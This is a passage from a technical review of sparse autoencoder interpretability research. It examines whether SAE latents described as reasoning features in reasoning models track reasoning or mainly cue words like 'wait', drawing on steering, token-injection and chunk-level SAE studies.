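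SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to steer somewhat better (Kendall's $\tau_b$ = 0.298, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Without ties, this would mean that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per position, but there was no clear correlation among the least sparse.

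This correlation compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the latents that are easier to describe within one SAE are also better for steering. The interpretability score also doesn't measure selectivity, although single-token latents are often easy to describe.

Selecting latents by their effect on the output made a larger difference. The table gives the mean steering scores. Wang and colleagues' method amplifies a latent and measures how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens rises or falls.

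| Selection method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents by output score raised steering performance by 71–80%. Wang and colleagues report that their method improved on this by another 52.5% on average, but the scores in the table imply about 30%. They also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, so some of the improvement may come from that choice. Even the highest score, 0.399, is low on a scale that goes up to 2.

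They then compared interpretability with the *gain* from selection, the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's steering score. The correlation was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness are unrelated among the latents that steer best, but a percentage gain can't establish this, because an SAE that steers badly before selection has more room for a large percentage improvement. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, so their gains could be smaller even if they still steered better after selection.

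### What selectivity predicts

The same arithmetic that hid the bed unit's importance applies to language models. Suppose that a latent fires on a share $p_i$ of all tokens, and that removing it raises the prediction loss by $\delta_i$ on average at those positions. Ignoring effects on later positions, the average loss over all text rises by

$$\Delta L_i = p_i\,\delta_i.$$

A narrow latent can matter more than a broad one on the tokens where it fires but less overall. If a latent for one word fires on 0.02% of tokens and removing it adds 1.0 to the loss on each one, the average loss rises by 0.0002. If a broad latent has only a hundredth of that effect per token, adding 0.01 to the loss when removed, but fires on 16% of tokens, the average loss rises by 0.0016, which is eight times as much.

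Average loss tends to make broad latents look important. A readout limited to one class or token tends to make narrow ones look important, especially if the researcher chooses the token because of its link to the latent. Cho and colleagues used this kind of readout when they removed single-token latents, so their results can't show that these latents matter more to the model's predictions in general.

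The image experiments suggest that selectivity predicts where damage will occur better than it predicts the total damage. In language models, even the location is harder to predict, because a latent that fires on one word may affect a different word, the model's confidence or the next layer's attention. The latent's output scores and the results of removing it are better guides than selectivity to what will change, and the effect of amplifying it is a better guide to how useful it is for steering.

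We still don't know whether narrow latents matter more each time they fire. A researcher could test this by comparing narrow and dense latents from the same layer, at positions where both contribute vectors of similar length, and measuring the changes in both the whole next-token distribution and the loss on later tokens. Reporting $p_i$ and $\delta_i$ separately would show whether a latent matters because it fires often or because the model depends on it at particular points.

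## A test case: latents described as reasoning features

Reasoning models are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often include words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", and some SAE latents are most active around these words. One group of researchers has described these latents as part of how the model reasons. Another group tested similar latents, some of them from the same SAE, and found none that met its criteria for tracking reasoning.

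### Selecting latents by reasoning words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Half of the training text was ordinary chat, and the rest was reasoning traces that the full DeepSeek-R1 model wrote while solving problems.

To find latents involved in reasoning, they first made a list of reasoning words. They took words that were much more common in the traces than in reference solutions to the same problems and removed those that are also common in books. From the rest they chose ten by hand, looking for words that express uncertainty ("perhaps"), reflection ("however") or exploration ("alternatively").

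They then gave each latent $i$ a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i(O)}{\sum_j \mu_j(O)}$$

Here $\mu_i(R)$ is the latent's mean activation near the reasoning words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i(O)$ is its mean activation everywhere else. $H_i$ is the normalised entropy of the latent's activation over the ten words. It is 1 if the latent responds equally around all ten and 0 if it responds around only one.

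The entropy factor filters out strict single-token latents. The first term is zero for a latent that responds around only one word, while an even split over two words keeps 43% of the term and an even split over five keeps 78%. But the score still measures activity near a list of words, regardless of the passage's function, so a latent for a family of sentence openers could score as highly as a latent for doubt.

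Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept the 46 that fired in contexts consistent with uncertainty, exploration or reflection and that promoted suitable tokens. The examples came only from reasoning traces, so this check couldn't show whether a latent also fires on "wait" in other kinds of text.

### The steering evidence

Galichin and colleagues tested the 46 latents by steering the model with each one, at twice the latent's maximum activation, while it solved problems. In one example, the model used about 1,500 tokens to convert a point to polar coordinates without steering and about 2,000 with it. The steered solution included a final round of checks and reached the same answer.

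They first measured how steering with each latent changed accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine latents raised it by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They then tested the nine best latents, plus latent 3942, which made answers shorter, on MATH-500, AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. The model answered each question four times, and its most common answer was scored. Without steering, it scored 53.3% on AIME with working that averaged about 12,400 tokens, 93.2% on MATH-500 with about 3,900, and 50.0% on GPQA with about 7,900. The table shows how steering with seven of the ten latents changed these scores, in percentage points. The changes in average working length are in brackets, in thousands of tokens.

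| Latent steered | Change on AIME 2024 | Change on MATH-500 | Change on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−1.3) | −0.2 (−0.5) | −3.5 (−1.2) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+2.3) | +2.2 (+0.2) | +2.0 (+0.6) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+1.6) | +1.8 (+0.2) | +4.0 (+0.4) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+1.7) | +0.8 (+0.8) | +1.0 (+1.1) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (+0.4) | +1.0 (+0.3) | +3.0 (+0.2) |
| 46691 | +3.4 (+1.6) | +1.0 (+0.3) | +4.0 (+0.1) |
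| 61104 | +13.4 (−0.4) | +1.8 (−0.3) | +3.0 (−0.4) |

Galichin and colleagues describe seven latents as improving both accuracy and depth of reasoning, but only five in the table raise every score and lengthen the model's reasoning. Latent 61104 has the largest gain on AIME (13.4 points, or only four more problems solved), but it shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks.

The MATH-500 scores are a weak test because the researchers used the same problems to choose the latents. Half a point is two or three problems out of 500, so chance could easily make several of 46 latents look helpful. The researchers did not use AIME or GPQA to choose the latents, and the six latents other than 3942 improved scores on both. This is better evidence, but all six comparisons use the same unsteered scores. If the model happened to do badly without steering, every latent would seem to help.

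The steering experiment also lacks a comparison with other directions. Steering with random latents at the same strength would show whether the effect is specific to these latents. Steering with a direction that only makes "wait" more likely would show whether the word alone is enough to raise scores. Ma and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which simple changes to the model's choice of tokens and the length of its output raised scores on such benchmarks.

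### Latents that appear after reasoning training

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the latents exist in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which the reasoning model was made. They trained an SAE on the base model with ordinary text, then continued training it in stages, switching to reasoning traces, the reasoning model, or both. They counted a latent as present if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder vector in the new SAE.

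None of the 46 latents were present on ordinary text in either the base model or the reasoning model. Only two (4%) were present in the base model on reasoning traces. After switching to both the reasoning model and reasoning traces, 60% or 51% were present, depending on which change came first.

This is the best evidence against treating the latents as simple word detectors. A base model processing the traces sees "wait" as often as the reasoning model does, so a latent that depended only on the word should have appeared there too. But the matching method misses many latents. At least 40% were absent even from the SAEs trained on both the reasoning model and its traces, where all of them should have been. Galichin and colleagues suggest that this probably happened because they continued training an old SAE rather than training a new one. They also acknowledge that the method may miss a latent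 if reasoning training rotates its direction.

The result therefore suggests that reasoning training changed the activations around these words, but it doesn't show how. The model may have learned to represent reflection, or it may have learned which phrases usually follow "wait" in its new style of writing.

The quality of the SAE is unclear. The 2025 version of the work reports that the SAE explains 68.5% of the variance in the model's activations, but Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report 84.2% in the conference version, even though the latents and steering scores are the same.

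### How a latent for "wait" can look reflective

Suppose a latent activates only on the word "wait", always with a strength of 1. A researcher looks for reasoning latents by comparing short passages of reasoning with other short passages, recording each latent's highest activation in every passage. The word occurs in 40% of the reasoning passages and 1% of the others.

A common measure of the difference is Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. For this latent it is

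$$d = \frac{0.40 - 0.01}{0.35} \approx 1.1.$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 is already large. When Ma and colleagues ranked real latents this way, the average $d$ of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across their main experiments. The imaginary word detector would therefore rank among the best candidates for a reasoning latent.

The latent could also pass a steering test. Its decoder vector might make the model more likely to write "wait", which usually comes before a check or a change of plan in the training text. The model would then continue with a check, making its written reasoning longer. The model would really be able to check its work, but that would not mean the latent represents checking.

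*Beyond Token Scale* uses two sentences to distinguish backtracking from the word "wait". A latent for backtracking should respond to "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without that word, but not to "Please wait by the entrance", which involves no backtracking.

### Injecting tokens into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues set three requirements for a genuine reasoning latent. It must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. And it must keep firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

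They tested six models in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones cover three layers each of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, plus the DeepSeek-R1 model and SAE that Galichin and colleagues used. They tested each of these seven setups on two sets of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems (s1K) and one of general questions. Six more configurations cover Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models, and the last two use different ways of ranking the latents.

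In each configuration, they compared 1,000 reasoning passages with 1,000 passages of general text and took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$. One Gemma 2 configuration had only 78 that met their minimum standards. For each latent, they listed the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning passages. They then inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary passages and measured how much the latent's activation rose compared with 500 passages without the insertion.

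They tried eight methods. In some, they put three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or replaced existing words with them. In others, they inserted two-word or three-word phrases, or a token with the words that often precede it. Each latent's class depends on the method that had the largest effect on it. The table gives the average share of candidates in each class over the 14 main configurations, calculated from the published counts.

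| Class | Cohen's $d$ after injection | Average share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

In these configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly to injected tokens. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but it widens to 43–96% when the additional ones are included. The Gemma 2 models were the least sensitive, with no more than 8% of candidates in the strongest class.

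The effects were often large. In eight of the 14 main configurations, inserting tokens produced a higher average $d$ than the average between reasoning text and ordinary text. Inserting three tokens in a 64-token passage could thus produce a larger $d$ than changing from web text to mathematical working.

#### Choosing the strongest of eight methods

Taking the best of eight results makes a latent more likely to count as token-driven. With 500 passages in each group, random variation would very rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2, even in eight attempts. The main concern is that the class shows only that some insertion worked, so a latent that needed a three-word phrase can end up in the same class as one that fires on a single word anywhere.

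For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics text, Ma and colleagues found that placing tokens at the start of the passage was the most effective method for 70% of latents. Methods that preserved context were rarely the most effective. This strengthens their case, because a latent that fires on tokens at the start can't depend on earlier reasoning.

In the same configuration, a significant response to injected tokens can still be much weaker than the response to reasoning text. Median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after injection and 144 on reasoning text, so for a typical latent the inserted tokens closed only about a third of the gap. Mean activation rose from 417 on ordinary text to 550 after injection, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but a few very strong latents seem to dominate the means. This configuration also had the most context-dependent latents, so the gap remaining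 after injection may be smaller in others.

#### Responding to tokens without being token-specific

Injection shows that certain tokens are enough to activate a latent, but not that the latent responds only to those tokens. Ma and colleagues called a candidate highly dependent on tokens if more than half of its activation fell on its 30 most activating tokens. Between 30% and 78% of candidates met this standard, depending on the configuration, with an average of 56%.

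The two measures often give different results. Layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B on the mathematics text had the lowest concentration of any main configuration, with a median share of 0.27, but the highest proportion of candidates that responded to injection, at 90%. In five of the seven layers tested, candidates from the general questions were more concentrated than those from the mathematics problems but less likely to respond to injection.

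This makes sense because words carry meaning. A latent that responds to lenders, however they are described, would fire if someone inserted "lender" into a recipe, and a latent for doubt might fire on an inserted "perhaps" because the word expresses doubt. Injection therefore can't distinguish a word detector from a latent that tracks meaning. Separating the two requires paraphrasing the text, as in the "bank" test, but Ma and colleagues did this only for latents that had not responded to injection. They rejected about three-quarters of the main candidates without testing a paraphrase.

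### Counterexamples written by a language model

For the context-dependent latents, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. Gemini received a latent's top tokens and several passages that activated it, and proposed a pattern that the latent might detect. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- False positives are texts without reasoning that fit the pattern. They counted if they activated the latent at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning passages.
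- False negatives are paraphrases of activating passages that keep the reasoning but change the wording. They counted if the latent's activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round and stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had three successes of each kind. It then judged whether the latent was a genuine reasoning latent.

Latent 1123 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B is a typical case. It fired on a passage in which the writer works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away. It also fired on a first-person description of filtering a colony's water supply that used "I first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". It did not fire on a paraphrase of the sticker problem that stated only the numbers and the subtraction. Gemini concluded that the latent detects a style of first-person, step-by-step narration, whether the steps are mental or physical.

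Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the 364 context-dependent latents in the main configurations, taking at most 20 from each. They also examined 126 from the additional configurations. None of the latents in either group met their criteria.

In each of six Gemma 3 layers, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for the mathematics problems were also in the top 100 for the general questions. This also supports the view that many candidates reflect writing style, because latents that tracked reasoning in general should appear in both lists. However, the two sets of text may also involve different kinds of reasoning.

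### Could a real reasoning latent have passed?

A result of zero out of 248 is informative only if the procedure would accept a real reasoning latent. Ma and colleagues did not include a positive control, which would be a latent already known to track a meaning. They could use Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, which fires on images of the bridge and on mentions of it in several languages, and test for "about the bridge" instead of "involves reasoning". If Gemini found enough counterexamples to reject that latent too, the procedure would be too strict.

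Tian and colleagues found that latents in the SAEs they tested fired on about 85–94% of new texts that resembled their examples. If a reasoning latent fires on 90% of faithful paraphrases, and each paraphrase is an independent test, then Gemini, writing 50 paraphrases over ten rounds, would have an 89% chance of producing at least three on which the latent doesn't fire.

However, Ma and colleagues report that 75% of searches ended much earlier, within two rounds, or ten paraphrases. A latent with 90% sensitivity would fail on at least three of ten paraphrases only about 7% of the time. Most of the latents were therefore probably much less sensitive, and excessive strictness can explain only a minority of the rejections.

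The figures on search length cover only 153 of the 248 latents in the main analysis. For three of those 153, the search reached its ten-round limit, which raises some doubt about whether every latent had systematic counterexamples of both kinds.

#### What counts as the same reasoning

The counterexamples also depend on what "reasoning" means. Latent 163, from the same layer as latent 1123, fired on instructions that give hikers the steps for crossing a mountain pass in the order they must be done. Gemini treated this text as free of reasoning. But working out the steps needed to reach a goal is a kind of planning, so a latent for planning should fire there. Such a latent would have a different meaning from the one Ma and colleagues were looking for.

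The sticker paraphrase has the opposite problem. In the original, the writer looks at the numbers and decides which operation to use. The paraphrase keeps the mathematics but states only the operation and the result, so a latent that tracked the process of deciding should not fire on it.

These experiments test how a model responds to text it reads. They can show whether a latent tracks reasoning described in the text, but a model might use a latent when solving a problem and not when reading a written solution. A stronger test would have the model solve the same problem twice, once allowed to use the cue words and once not, then compare the latent's activations at the points where the model changes its approach.

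The study also did not test the 46 latents chosen by Galichin and colleagues as a group. It used their SAE but selected candidates by Cohen's $d$, so some of the 46 may not have been candidates. Gemini's verdicts were less confident for this SAE. Of its 248 main verdicts, 236 had high confidence, and six of the other 12 were for latents from the DeepSeek-R1 model on the mathematics problems.

Ma and colleagues are careful about most of these limits. They present their results as evidence about individual latents selected by activation. They leave open that a latent may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that many latents together may represent reasoning.

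### A cue can still have a function

Even a latent that responds only to "wait" could take part in reasoning. After the model outputs "wait", the word becomes part of the input for predicting the next one. If later layers use the latent's direction to start a check, the latent would help cause reflection even though it represents only a word. Similarly, the DNA latent's activation on apostrophes improved the prediction of the sequence that followed.

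Steering results can't settle this. Ma and colleagues steered with the top three latents for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, again at twice their maximum activation:

| Latent steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal, which is wrong for two of the three latents. With latent 1053, the number of correct answers on GPQA fell from 75 to 27, a score of 13.6%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because the added vector disrupted its writing in general. Testing random latents at the same strength would have shown whether the damage depended on these particular directions.

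These results don't contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported. The models differ, and Galichin and colleagues chose their latents partly because steering with them had already helped.

Both sets of benchmark results come from amplifying latents, so they can't show whether the model relies on those latents. To test this for a "wait" latent, a researcher could leave the word in the model's working and subtract the latent's contribution wherever it fires. If the model then continued without checking its work, but kept its grammar and mathematical knowledge, the latent would have a specialised function in reflection. If the model still checked its work, either the latent would be unnecessary or other latents would carry the same information.

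### Training SAEs on longer passages

The failure to find reasoning latents may be due more to SAEs than to models. Most SAEs reconstruct one position at a time, which favours whatever is distinctive about the current token. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues instead trained SAEs on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens.

Averaging weakens anything that occurs at only one position. Suppose that every activation in a chunk of $L$ tokens contains the same component $c$, such as the topic, and that one position also contains a component $w$ for the word "wait". The average is

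$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t = c + \frac{w}{L}.$$

In a chunk of 64 tokens, the topic keeps its full strength, while the word keeps less than 2% of its strength. This removes much of the advantage that a stable cue has under a sparsity penalty. Very common words still have some effect because they occur many times in each chunk.

Wang and colleagues compared several designs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same training text, dictionary size and average number of active latents. One, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs a chunk's own average. Another, Cross-Chunk, uses one chunk to predict the average of the next or previous chunk in the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately, so wording that appears in only one helps little with the prediction.

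The share of latents that passed the test for a concept beyond surface wording rose from 17.2% with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE to 34.8% with Mean-Chunk. The difference is far too large to be due to sampling. But about two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk latents still failed, and a latent can pass by representing a topic unrelated to reasoning.

Cross-Chunk did best at finding another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words. It ranked the correct passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. Some advantage was to be expected, since Cross-Chunk trains on a very similar task.

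The result most relevant to reasoning concerns backtracking. After Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the cases, while both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. This suggests that the model's activations contain information about backtracking beyond those words, and that the ordinary SAE largely fails to isolate it. But recall has to be judged together with the false alarm rate, because a detector that fired on every passage would have 100% recall. Detection also can't show that the model uses the information.

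#### What averaging loses

A chunk-level latent has one activation for the whole chunk, so it can't show whether the model represents a change of plan before the word "wait", on it, or several tokens later. It also weakens the signal from short events. A change of plan that spans 16 tokens in a 512-token chunk keeps about 3% of its strength, and the signal from the "rabbit" units, which were active on a single line break, would almost disappear.

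Zero-ablation is also harder, because the researcher has to know where the latent is active. Steering doesn't require this, since the researcher can simply add the decoder vector. Mean-Chunk had the best steering results in the comparison, but these can't show at which positions the model relies on the latent.

#### Temporal SAEs

Another approach keeps a separate activation for every token but encourages some latents to stay active from one token to the next. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) reserves 20% of the latents for high-level properties, such as the subject of a passage, and leaves the rest free to represent details that change with each token. The high-level latents must reconstruct as much of the activation as they can on their own, and the full set then reconstructs what they missed.

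An extra term in the loss makes the high-level latents consistent. Let $z_t$ be their activations at one position and $z_{t-1}$ their activations at the position before it. For each text in a training batch, part of this term is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t,\,z^{(j)}_{t-1})}},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $j$ runs over all the texts in the batch, including the text itself. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens have similar activations and tokens from other texts have different ones. With two texts, it is 0.31 if the similarity is 1 within the text and 0 with the other text, but 0.69 if both similarities are 0. A high-level latent that fired only on "wait" would be silent on the neighbouring tokens, so it would do nothing to reduce this loss.

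Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-160M, the high-level activations for exam questions grouped by subject and by question, while the low-level ones grouped by part of speech. The method therefore separates topic from grammar quite well without labels.

Reasoning may be harder to capture this way. Bhalla and colleagues assume that high-level properties stay roughly constant throughout a text. That assumption fits a subject such as genetics better than a moment of doubt, which may begin and end within a sentence. This difference could help explain why a Temporal SAE was one of the two token-level SAEs that detected less than 5% of backtracking without cue words, although Wang and colleagues used a different model and their own training setup.

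### Using these latents to study training

The interpretation of these latents matters because other researchers have started to build on it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) cites ReasonScore as "direct evidence" that SAE latents can expose internal reasoning mechanisms. It examines how easy and hard problems strengthen or weaken reasoning latents during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers.

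If a latent responds mainly to "wait", its average activation across all tokens will rise whenever training makes the model write the word more often, even if the model doesn't check its work any better. A researcher can test for this by comparing the latent's average activation on "wait" alone before and after training. If that stays the same while the overall average rises, the model is probably just using the word more. Counting how often the model finds and corrects its own mistakes would also help, because that measure doesn't depend on the latent or on the words the model uses.
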